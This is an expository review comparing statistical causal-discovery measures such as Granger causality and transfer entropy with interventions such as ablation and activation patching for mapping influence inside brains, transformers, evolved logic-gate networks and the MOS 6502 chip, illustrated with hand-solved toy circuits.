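# Observational causal discovery versus intervention for mapping information flow inside neural networks

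## Two ways to map what influences what inside a network

Observational causal discovery is the attempt to infer which variables influence which from records of their values alone. In a neural network, biological or artificial, the variables are the activities of the network's parts. The result is a map with a node for each part and an edge between two nodes wherever the statistics suggest a link. Neuroscientists have drawn such maps for decades, and language model researchers have more recently begun to do the same. The alternative is intervention, in which an experimenter silences, stimulates or overwrites one part and draws edges only to the parts that change in response.

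The two procedures can give very different maps of the same network. Intervention is closer to what people usually mean by influence, but it requires at least one experiment for each part tested, and many of those experiments are not feasible in a living brain. A recording gives candidate edges for every pair of recorded parts at once, so researchers need to know when they can trust those edges without doing the experiments.

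### Nodes, weights and the residual stream

An artificial neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are called activations, and a unit that computes a single activation is called a neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

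Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream for each token's position. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is often used as a test case for this kind of work, the vector has 768 entries. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, because it is just the sum of the token's starting vector and whatever the earlier layers have added.

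Two kinds of component add to the stream: attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds there, and adds the result at the current position. An MLP is a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Researchers say a component "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream's contents by its input weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

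### Why a known wiring diagram leaves the question open

GPT-2's weights are public, but its edges still have to be found because the wiring rules out almost none of them. According to a proposition in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers and positions, and every component reads from it. Whatever one head writes is therefore available to every later component.

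*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when each head and each MLP is a single node. Of these, 28,512 run from one head to another. Each pair of heads in different layers has three edges because the later head uses the stream separately to form a query (what to look for), a key (what each position offers for matching) and a value (what to copy). Dividing the network into smaller nodes increases the count greatly. With a separate node for each component at each token position, the graphs in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) average about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one standard task, and over 25 million for Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. With single neurons as nodes, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, counted 630 million candidate connections in GPT-2 small.

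The weights somewhat narrow down which components could influence which. Wang scored every pair by how well the directions in which one component writes align with the directions in which the other reads, and found that 70–89% of head pairs scored far from chance, some strongly aligned and others less aligned than random directions would be. But Wang stresses that such a score shows which connections the weights permit, not which ones the network uses on a given input. A head whose weights let it copy a person's name forward will copy no name on a prompt without names. Finding out which connections matter, for which behaviour and on which inputs, therefore requires running the network.

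### Seeing and doing

The conditional probability p(y|x) is the probability that a variable Y has the value y among cases where X happens to have the value x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished this from p(y|do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets X to x. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines p(y|do(x)) exactly, using a set of equations that each compute one variable from its causes and some outside randomness. It is the probability of y after the equation for X is replaced with the constant x and every other equation is left unchanged. Because X's usual causes no longer determine its value, any difference that the choice of x makes to Y must come through X.

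In their medical example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients live and all others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others live.

Someone who only reads the records finds that 29% of all patients took the drug and that 21.5% took it and lived:

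p(alive | drug) = 0.215 / 0.29 ≈ 0.74

Among patients who did not take it the figure is 0.32, and the drug looks like a success. Now force it on everyone. Only the resistant quarter survives:

p(alive | do(drug)) = 0.25

If no one gets the drug, survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. The drug does harm on average. It looks helpful in the records because resistance raises the chances of both getting the drug (by way of blood pressure) and surviving, so about 74% of the treated patients are resistant, compared with 25% of the population. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that distorts the apparent link between them or creates one where there is none.

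Analysts can make the same mistake about units in a network. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, give an example with two neurons. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, but the brain alternates between a state in which only A is busy and one in which only B is. Over a whole recording, the two are negatively correlated, and an analyst who cannot see the state will conclude that A inhibits B. They also point out that a single unseen third neuron could produce any joint pattern of activity in two others.

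The input to an artificial network is always a confounder. Given a prompt, a transformer computes its activations without any randomness, so all the variation in a recording comes from differences between prompts, and every component depends on the prompt. A toy example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how misleading a confounder can be. Suppose someone rolls two dice and writes down only their sum and their difference. Whenever the sum is 2, the difference is 0. But if they cross out the sum and write 2 in its place, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at 1/6, because the sum has no effect on the difference.

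Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Association concerns how observing one variable should change one's beliefs about another. Intervention concerns what happens to one variable when somebody sets another. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a case already observed if some variable had been different. The short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives an example of an intervention, a shop doubling its price. The shop cannot predict the result from its sales data alone, since customers may behave differently under the new price. A counterfactual from the drug example is that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug.

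Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one rung almost always leave the answers on higher rungs undetermined. Determining them requires experiments or assumptions about the mechanism, not more data of the same kind. They note, however, that anyone who has the mechanism's equations can compute the answer on any rung.

A trained network falls under that exception. Its equations are known, and a researcher can run the same prompt twice, with and without a change to one activation, which no trial on patients can do. Activation patching, the standard experiment on language models, makes this change by replacing the activation with its value from a run on another prompt. If everything downstream can change in response, the comparison gives the activation's total effect along all paths. To isolate its direct effect on one later part of the network, the researcher has to hold the parts in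 between at their original values.

### Three questions inside "information flow"

The phrase "information flows from A to B" can mean three things in research papers. It can mean that A predicts B, so that knowing A's activity makes it easier to guess B's. It can mean that A carries information about some other variable, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the variable from the activations. Or it can mean that changing A changes B.

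Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate the last two using the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, an investigator may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer produces it, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the investigator may say that this intervention has this effect on the prompts tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. To show that the distinction matters in practice, Joshi and colleagues point to work in which a probe reads a property from the activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

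Intervention can also reveal an influence that observation misses. If an activation is 5 on every prompt in the recording, it carries no information about anything else, so no observational method can detect its influence. Setting it to zero might still wreck the output.

Mehler and Kording blame some of the confusion on vocabulary. "Connectivity", "flow" and "causality" suggest a mechanism to an ordinary reader, but the statistics behind them measure correlation or gain in prediction. Mehler and Kording would prefer that researchers use those plainer terms, and they include one of Kording's own earlier papers among those with misleading wording.

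### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

*Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) sets out neuroscience's standard vocabulary for these distinctions. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, made up of synapses between neurons and fibre pathways between regions. It gives a sparse directed graph. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between activities, most simply a correlation. It gives a number for every pair of elements, whether or not they are physically connected, and the number is the same in both directions. Effective connectivity is the influence of one element on another, which can differ between the two directions.

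Researchers disagree about how to classify methods that use time order. Sporns lists Granger causality and transfer entropy, which both measure how far the past of one signal helps to predict another, among the ways to estimate effective connectivity. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, class them as directed *functional* connectivity and reserve "effective" for connectivity inferred from an explicit model of how hidden neural states drive one another. The second usage is safer because both methods still measure dependencies between recorded signals, and a confounder that reaches one signal sooner than the other will also produce a directed dependency.

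*Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* notes that the brain's wiring constrains influence without determining it. The same holds for a transformer, where the weights are the structural connectivity and correlations between activations are the functional connectivity. To find effective connectivity, a neuroscientist has to posit a model of the mechanism and fit it to data, but for a transformer the network itself is that model.

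Researchers disagree about how much functional connectivity can show about causes. Reid, Headley and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation*, argue that even simple correlation narrows the set of likely causal models, which makes it a good starting point. Mehler and Kording reply that it does not narrow the set at all if every pair of recorded variables may share an unrecorded cause. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because the answer depends largely on how much of the system is recorded. A missing correlation is decent evidence against a strong link when most of the relevant variables are recorded, but weak evidence when few are.

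### What differs between a brain and an artificial network

Researchers can record a far larger share of an artificial network than of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that electrodes can record several thousand neurons at a time, and that calcium imaging, an optical method, can record about a million cortical neurons in mice. No method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving every spike. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings from 699 probe insertions in 139 mice across 12 laboratories, which yielded 75,708 well-isolated neurons. That is about 108 per probe, and most sessions used two probes, so only a couple of hundred neurons were recorded together, which is necessary for mapping an edge between them.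 In an artificial network, a researcher can get the response of every neuron to as many inputs as desired (*Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, 2021).

Those responses have no recording noise, and a second run gives the same numbers, but this helps observational methods less than it seems. Mehler and Kording grant that one could in principle estimate the interactions between neurons from spikes alone if one recorded every neuron, knew how each turns input into output, and the neurons were noisy. Noise private to one unit acts as a small natural experiment because it changes that unit and nothing upstream of it, but a transformer has no such noise.

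Feedback makes causal discovery harder in the brain than in a transformer. Coupling in the brain is largely reciprocal, as Friston and colleagues note, and methods that assume causes and effects form a graph without cycles fail on the resulting loops. Within one pass through a transformer, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so half of the possible arrows can be ruled out before looking at the data.

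Interventions are easier to run in a language model than in an animal. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch selected neurons on or off, has made causal experiments in animals far more precise, and Zanichelli and colleagues report proposals to apply it systematically to entire small nervous systems such as that of the worm *C. elegans*. In mammals, however, an experimenter can still reach few cells, in one animal, for a limited time, and no other laboratory can go back to the same neuron. Ablating a head in GPT-2 takes a few lines of code, and anyone can repeat it on the same head. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and since heads can back each other up, an experimenter would ideally test them in combination too. There are 2^144 combinations, about 2 × 10^43, so inferring influence from recorded activity remains tempting even where each intervention is easy.

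## Granger causality and transfer entropy, from hand-solved circuits to artificial networks

Granger causality and transfer entropy are the standard ways to infer the direction of influence between two recorded signals. Both infer that X influences Y if X's past helps predict what Y does next. In a circuit small enough to solve by hand, one can calculate each measure and compare it with the effect of setting X. The measures can indicate an influence when X has no effect on Y, and can miss it when X is Y's only cause. Both errors also occur in larger networks.

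### Two measures of predictive gain

An analyst who wants the Granger causality from X to Y fits two regressions. One predicts Y's next value from Y's own past, and the other predicts it from the pasts of Y and X together. If X's past helps, adding it makes the errors smaller. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances:

F(X→Y) = ln (error variance without X's past / error variance with X's past)

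The value is 0 when X's past adds nothing and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when it halves the error variance. The idea goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and the economist Clive Granger put it in terms of regression in 1969.

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, uses entropy in place of error variance. The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a constant. Transfer entropy is the uncertainty about Y's next value that X's past removes once Y's own past has removed what it can:

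T(X→Y) = H(Y next | Y past) − H(Y next | Y past, X past)

Information theorists call this difference a conditional mutual information and write it I(Y next; X past | Y past).

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the two measures agree up to a factor of two when all the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The proof is short when Y is a single number. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe·v), in units called nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). What remains uncertain about Y after a regression is the error, so each entropy in T is half the logarithm of an error variance, plus a constant. The constants cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

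F(X→Y) = 2 T(X→Y)

With Gaussian data, the choice between Granger causality and transfer entropy is therefore a matter of convenience. With other data, transfer entropy can detect nonlinear dependence that a linear regression misses, but it is harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Granger statistic has a known distribution in large samples, so an analyst can test whether a value differs from zero. They knew of no such general result for transfer entropy. They also warn that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can identify its physical causes unambiguously.

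### Three circuits with known answers

Suppose a hidden signal Z takes a fresh random value at every step. X repeats Z one step later and Y repeats it two steps later, each with some noise of its own:

X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise

Z and the two noises are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Y's past is no use for predicting Y, because each value of Y contains a new draw of Z, so the error variance without X is 1 + 1 = 2. But X(t−1) contains Z(t−2), the very value that Y is about to repeat, mixed with an equal amount of noise. The best guess at Z(t−2) is half of X(t−1), which leaves a variance of 0.5. Y's own noise adds 1, for a total of 1.5:

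F(X→Y) = ln (2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.29

Holding X at any value has no effect on Y. F is exactly 0 from Y to X, so the map shows a one-way arrow from X to Y, even though that connection does not exist. The time order here shows only which signal Z reaches first, so the arrow would point the other way if Z reached Y before X.

Recording Z accurately removes the false arrow. With Z's past in both regressions, the only error left is Y's own noise, so both error variances are 1 and F = ln 1 = 0. If the recording of Z contains measurement noise with variance 1, the error variances are 1.5 and 1.33, and a false arrow of about 0.12 remains. False links also appear in larger networks. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) works out the values of transfer entropy and causation entropy for several families of Gaussian networks. In directed trees, where branches share ancestors, transfer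 entropy without the right conditioning gives many links that are not in the network. Causation entropy, which is transfer entropy that also conditions on the pasts of other nodes, is positive only for the direct links.

An even simpler circuit produces the opposite error, where transfer entropy misses a real cause. Suppose X alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and Y copies X with a delay of one step. Y's past fully determines its next value, so H(Y next | Y past) = 0. X has no uncertainty left to remove, so T(X→Y) = 0. Yet X is the only cause of Y, and holding X at 0 makes Y go to 0 and stay there.

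This loss can also be partial. Suppose Y's next value is X plus noise, where X and the noise each have variance 1, and Y's past predicts a share s of the variance of X. Then F = ln(2 − s). X has the same effect on Y whatever s is, but F falls from 0.69 when s is 0 to 0.10 when s is 0.9, and to 0 when s is 1. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) studies how correlation lowers the measured value, and uses the Gaussian equivalence to extend its penalty from Granger causality to transfer entropy.

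The last circuit uses exclusive or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. X is a fresh coin flip at every step, and

Y(t+1) = X(t) XOR Y(t)

with Y starting from a coin flip as well. Y's past leaves its next value at even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and adding X's past removes it all. So T(X→Y) = 1 bit, and X seems to send one bit to Y at every step. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, who use this example, then consult the two signals in the opposite order. X's past alone also leaves Y's next value at even odds, and adding Y's past removes all the uncertainty. By that reckoning the whole bit comes from Y. In truth it belongs to neither signal alone, because each is useless without the other. Information of this kind, which two variables carry only jointly, is called synergy. A linear Granger test would give 0 here,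 since XOR leaves no linear trace.

James and colleagues then make the output a third signal, Z. X and Y are both coin flips, and Z's next value is X XOR Y. T(X→Z) and T(Y→Z) are both 0, and so is every pairwise mutual information, although X and Y together determine Z completely. Causation entropy detects the dependence, giving 1 bit from X given Y and 1 bit from Y given X, but the total of 2 bits is more than Z can hold, which is 1 bit.

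### A measure built on intervention

Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure called information flow that has the same form as mutual information but uses Pearl's do-probabilities. As Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020) write it in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the flow from X to Y is

I(X→Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / q(y) ]

where q(y) is the average of p(y | do(x)) over all the values of x, weighted by how often each occurs. The fraction compares how Y behaves when somebody sets X to one particular value with how Y behaves on average when somebody sets X. If the choice of value makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and the flow is 0. Replacing every do(x) with plain x gives the ordinary mutual information, which confounders can inflate.

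In the copying circuit, X is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Setting X to 0 makes Y's next value 0 with certainty, and setting it to 1 makes it 1, so q(y) is ½ for either value:

I(X→Y next) = ½ log₂ (1 / ½) + ½ log₂ (1 / ½) = 1 bit

Y's next value depends only on X, so setting Y's *present* value does not change it, and the flow from Y to its own future is 0. Intervention attributes the whole bit to X, while transfer entropy attributes it to Y's past. Ordinary mutual information cannot distinguish between them because it is 1 bit in both cases.

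In the XOR circuit, if we set X and leave Y's present value to chance, Y's next value is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the flow from X is 0. A second form of the measure also sets other variables to fixed values. If Y's present value is one of them, the flow from X is 1 bit.

| Circuit | Transfer entropy, X to Y | Information flow, X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Z drives X, then Y | 0.21 bits | 0 |
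| Y copies an alternating X | 0 | 1 bit |
| Y next = X XOR Y | 1 bit | 0 if only X is set, 1 bit if Y is set too |

An intervention establishes whether there is an effect, provided that the experimenter compares runs that are otherwise identical, but it does not determine how to divide up a joint effect. If we run the XOR circuit twice from the same state and flip X in one of the runs, Y's next value always differs between them. Activation patching makes this kind of comparison separately for each prompt.

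Information flow also depends on how much the cause varies. In Schamberg and colleagues' lottery example, winning has a large effect on what a person spends, but so few people win that the lottery as a variable carries almost no information about spending. For the same reason, an activation that never varies across prompts has an information flow of 0 to everything else, even if ablating it would change the output.

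### Transfer entropy and the word "flow"

James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy does not measure information flow. They count something as flow from X to Y only if it can be traced to X's past alone. Their diagnosis rests on a way of splitting up what two sources, here X's past and Y's past, reveal about a target:

total information = redundant + unique to X + unique to Y + synergistic

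Redundant information is what either source would give without the other. Conditioning on Y's past removes this redundant information but adds synergistic information, which X gives only when Y is known, so it doesn't simply subtract Y's contribution, as people often assume. Transfer entropy is therefore the sum of X's unique information and the synergistic information. James and colleagues would call only the unique part flow, though they admit that nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure it. They also object to drawing the result as a graph, because an edge joins two nodes and the XOR relation involves three.

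Some years earlier, Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, had defended transfer entropy for a narrower purpose. In their view, how much a source helps to predict a target and how much it affects the target are different quantities, and both are worth measuring. They compared the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They chose rule 54, which produces a background that repeats over time, with small patterns called gliders travelling across it.

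For influence moving one cell to the right, average transfer entropy was 0.080 bits when conditioned on the target cell's past alone, and 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the other neighbour. Ay and Polani's information flow was 0.523 bits. Much of the difference comes from the background, where a cell repeats itself so regularly that its own past predicts it almost perfectly, leaving transfer entropy close to zero. But a single cell could not produce such a long cycle without its neighbours, and setting a neighbour to another value would have changed what the cell did next. The background behaves like the copying circuit on a larger scale. Transfer entropy is high at the gliders, the moving patterns that most people would say carry information across the row. Information flow is no higher there than in the background, because it measures the mechanism, and the same rule applies everywhere.

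The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. James and colleagues accept that transfer entropy measures a reduction in uncertainty, and Lizier and Prokopenko do not offer it as a test for causes. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first using information flow, wherever possible, to establish which sources have a causal effect on the target, and only then using transfer entropy to describe what passes along those links. Anyone mapping influence therefore needs a method other than transfer entropy to identify the links. James and colleagues also conjecture that Ay and Polani's information flow measure shares the flaw they found in transfer entropy, and the two answers it gives for XOR support this conjecture.

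### Digital brains with known wiring

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often networks contain XOR-like parts, common drivers and repeating signals. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested this on small evolved networks. Each of these digital brains has 16 binary neurons joined by logic gates with two inputs and one output. They evolved 100 populations of brains to detect the direction of motion and another 100 to locate a sound, each for 10,000 generations. Perfect motion detectors evolved in 98 populations and perfect sound locators in 71.

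They first calculated transfer entropy's error for each of the 16 possible gates, with coin flips as inputs. Transfer entropy is correct for a gate that copies or inverts one input, but it misses the whole bit for XOR and its inverse, and part of the information for AND, OR and their relatives. The output of an AND gate, for example, has 0.81 bits of entropy, and each input alone accounts for 0.31, which leaves 0.19 bits unattributed. They removed gates one at a time to find which ones each brain needed, then applied these figures to those gates. They calculated that transfer entropy could account for at most 3.31 bits per motion detector and would misjudge at least 1.33. For sound locators, the figures were 3.95 and 2.39.

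They then analyzed the brains as a neuroscientist would, recording every neuron while a brain did its task, computing transfer entropy for every pair, and counting any value above zero as an edge. They compared the results with a map of true influences, built from the wiring and a full table of how each neuron's next state depends on all the others. In motion detectors, transfer entropy found 69.8% of the true edges and wrongly reported an edge in 6.4% of the pairs that had none. For sound locators, the rates were 80.9% and 15.0%.

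Despite those rates, most of the edges on the resulting maps were false, because true edges are rare. An average motion detector had 13.1 correct edges and 15.2 false ones, and an average sound locator had 21.5 and 34.4. Sixteen neurons make 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron with itself, and the reported rates imply that only about 19 of those are real connections in a typical motion detector. Even a low false-alarm rate on the other 237 pairs produces more false edges than the true ones transfer entropy finds. A stricter threshold removes true edges along with false ones. At the same rates, a map of a sparsely wired network with thousands of units would consist almost entirely of false edges.

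Some of the false arrows pointed backwards along paths that carry influence in only one direction. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami explain that periodic signals can create such accidental correlations. The conditions were far better than in any laboratory. The neurons had no noise, all of them were recorded under every possible input, and each state depended only on the one before it, so it was clear how much of the past to include. More data of the same kind would not have helped. The analysis mainly lacked conditioning on the other neurons, which would catch some common drivers and expose XOR gates but needs far more data as the number of neurons grows.

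### What counts as time in a trained network

The digital brains run in steps, so the past has an obvious meaning. Most trained networks compute an answer in one pass, so researchers have to decide what counts as time before they can apply Granger causality or transfer entropy. They have tried several definitions.

Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017), in *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, measured transfer entropy across successive images. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They then ran it on the pictures of one class at a time and recorded each unit as 1 if its activation exceeded 0.001 and as 0 otherwise. The transfer entropy from unit i to unit j is how much i's response to one picture improves the prediction of j's response to the next. Where the average over the ten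 classes fell *below* a threshold, they added a weak feedback link from the later unit to the earlier one. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.6%, but fell to about 18% when they shuffled the feedback weights.

The improvement is evidence that their feedback links help with classification, but it provides little evidence about which unit influences which. A feedforward network with fixed weights retains no information from one picture to the next. If the pictures come in random order, each unit's response to a picture is independent of all responses to the previous one, so the true transfer entropy is zero for every pair of units, however strong the weight between them. Herzog and colleagues report a mean transfer entropy of 0.8 for the original network. That figure must come from something other than one unit acting on another, such as the order of the pictures or the estimation method.

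In *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021) also used successive examples, but during training, when the weights change after each one. They recorded whether each neuron's output exceeded a threshold, computed transfer entropy from neurons in one layer to neurons in the layer before, and multiplied each weight's update by (1 − transfer entropy). With this method, a small network learning XOR needed about 62 passes through the data on average, against about 250 for ordinary training. The method also needed fewer passes on all ten standard datasets they tested, and was more accurate on six.

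Here too, the benefit does not show that the transfer entropy values measure influence. Transfer entropy to a binary target must lie between 0 and 1 bit. Moldovan and colleagues report values of around −6 and +6, and they acknowledge that negative values are inconsistent with their formula. A value of −6 makes a weight's update seven times larger, and a value of +6 reverses it. Some of the gain may therefore come from a change in step size. They note that ordinary training on XOR generally needed fewer passes with a higher learning rate. Training also adds a hidden driver, because all the neurons drift together as the weights change.

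The same team later applied the method to larger image classifiers. In *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024), they limited it to the last two layers because computing it for all pairs of neurons would take too long. In *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024), they plotted transfer entropy between neighbouring layers to follow the course of training, and acknowledged that it is not a definitive test of causality. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) treated each full pass through the training data as a time step to study grokking, in which a model that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to do well on new data. All this work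 uses transfer entropy to speed up training or to describe it. It can succeed at either even if the edges don't match what an intervention would show, so its success is not evidence that they match.

### Networks without noise

The order of the layers seems a better choice of time axis for a transformer, since influence within one pass runs only from earlier layers to later ones. Different prompts can supply the repeated observations that the statistics require. But the network contains no randomness, so the residual stream just before a layer, taken at all token positions, completely determines what the layer computes. Conditioning on the whole stream therefore leaves no uncertainty about the next layer, and every head in between has a transfer entropy of zero. As in the copying circuit, overwriting the head's output would still change everything computed from it.

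An analyst can avoid the zeros by conditioning on less, such as only the target neuron's past, but any variable left out can then act as a hidden driver, like Z. If each unit had its own noise, the analyst could condition on every common cause and still have some variation left in X, but a transformer's units have no such noise. Conditional-independence tests on transformers have the same problem.

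Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, argue that there are two legitimate notions of influence, which differ because they assume different interventions. Suppose three people write a document in turn, each adding a section and passing it on. The second writer contributed one section but could have changed the first as well. Janzing and colleagues measure contribution by the noise that each variable adds to what it inherits, so a variable that only copies its predecessor contributes nothing. By that standard, the prompt contributes everything in a transformer and the components contribute nothing. Patching measures the other kind of influence, the difference that a component would make if somebody changed it.

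Continuous activations can also make the measures infinite. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, consider a variable V whose next value is an exact function of V and another variable U. The transfer entropy from U to V is zero if U makes no difference, but they prove that it is infinite if V alone leaves a continuous range of possible next values. Learning U narrows that range to a single point, and specifying a point on a continuous scale takes infinitely many bits. The Gaussian formula gives the same result because the denominator of its ratio, the error variance with U's past included, is zero.

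An infinite transfer entropy can show that an influence exists, but not how strong it is. Bian and Bollt compare two rules for combining numbers U and V between 0 and 1, and transfer entropy is infinite for both. The first rule adds U and V and keeps the fractional part. The second multiplies the sum by 100 before keeping the fractional part. Someone who knows U and V to two decimal places can predict the first result quite well but cannot predict the second at all.

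Adding noise makes the values finite but not informative. For rules that multiply a number by d and keep the fractional part, Bian and Bollt show that uniform noise of size ε gives a value of ln(1/ε) whatever d is, so the result depends only on the noise the analyst chose. Sorting values into bins works better. With bins of width Δ, the information is ln(1/Δ) − ln d, which correctly falls as d grows and the rule scrambles its input more. With 300 bins, it is about 5.0 nats for d = 2 and 3.4 for d = 10. The ranking is meaningful, but the numbers still depend on the bin width.

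This matters for the studies of trained networks, which all have to make such a choice. Herzog and colleagues set their threshold just above zero, while Moldovan and colleagues searched for the threshold that made training work best. Without bins, the computed value would be very large but finite, because computers store numbers with limited precision, and it would mostly reflect that precision.

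### The missing test on transformers

Token position is the remaining candidate for the time axis. A neuron in a language model has one activation per token, so a long text gives a long series for each neuron. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) treats token positions as time steps and equates next-token prediction with Granger causal inference. Its argument is theoretical and concerns what a model can learn from word order, not which parts of the model influence which others.

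No one appears to have published a Granger test on a transformer's own activations and then checked the edges by patching. The nearest studies each cover only part of this. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether a network trained to forecast several time series can reveal Granger causality among those series, so the edges describe the data rather than the network. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) studies edges inside transformers and tests them by intervention. It ranks the upstream neurons and attention dimensions that feed a given neuron, keeps the highest-ranked ones unchanged, replaces the rest with their average values, and measures how closely the neuron's input still follows the original. But the ranking is not a Granger test and does not use time series.

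A test that treats tokens as time steps would have two predictable weaknesses. Much of an earlier layer's effect on a later one occurs at the same token, so a method that looks only at past tokens cannot detect it. The text also drives every neuron at once, as Z drives X and Y. If the word "New" excites one neuron and "York" excites another, the first neuron's activity will predict the second's whether or not the two are connected.

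Such a test would also allow a check that is not possible with brain recordings. While a model reads a fixed text, no neuron can influence an earlier layer, at the same token or any later one. Any Granger arrow from a later layer to an earlier one would therefore be false, and counting these arrows would give a first estimate of the error rate before any activations are patched.

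## Granger causality on a microprocessor and on brain recordings

Neuroscientists mostly apply Granger causality to brains whose connections nobody fully knows, so they have nothing to check the result against. They can check it on a computer chip, because engineers know what every part is for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a chip as if it were a brain, using lesions as well as recordings.

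Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated copy to run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three "behaviours". The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play, so the recordings cover only what the chip does as a game starts up.

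### Five signals from a chip

A brain electrode often picks up the summed activity of many cells near its tip, called a local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated this signal by adding up the switching of neighbouring transistors at five places on the chip. Two were in the decoder, which determines what each instruction requires. The others were the status bits (flags about the latest result), the registers (small stores for numbers) and the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. They then ran a conditional Granger analysis, which included past values of the remaining signals in both regressions.

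The analysis correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator. For Donkey Kong, it also found a link between the two parts of the decoder, which in fact work independently. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The inferred map differed between games even though the chip's wiring is the same in all of them.

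Jonas and Kording do not trace these errors to their causes. The regressions left out the clock, a regular pulse that times the switching across the whole chip, and this may have caused some of the errors. The summing may also have contributed, because it merges transistors that do different jobs. So although the simulation gave the state of every transistor, we can infer little from the errors about how Granger analysis would do with complete data. Complete data would create a different problem because the chip has no randomness. Conditioning on every transistor would leave nothing for any one of them to predict, as in a transformer.

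Simple correlations were no better a guide. Most pairs among 64 transistors were only very weakly correlated, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent was very poor at predicting how often many of them switched together. A graph with an edge for every strong pairwise correlation would have had almost no edges, even though everything in the device depends on its wiring.

### Breaking transistors one at a time

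Jonas and Kording also forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The rest, almost 45%, stopped none.

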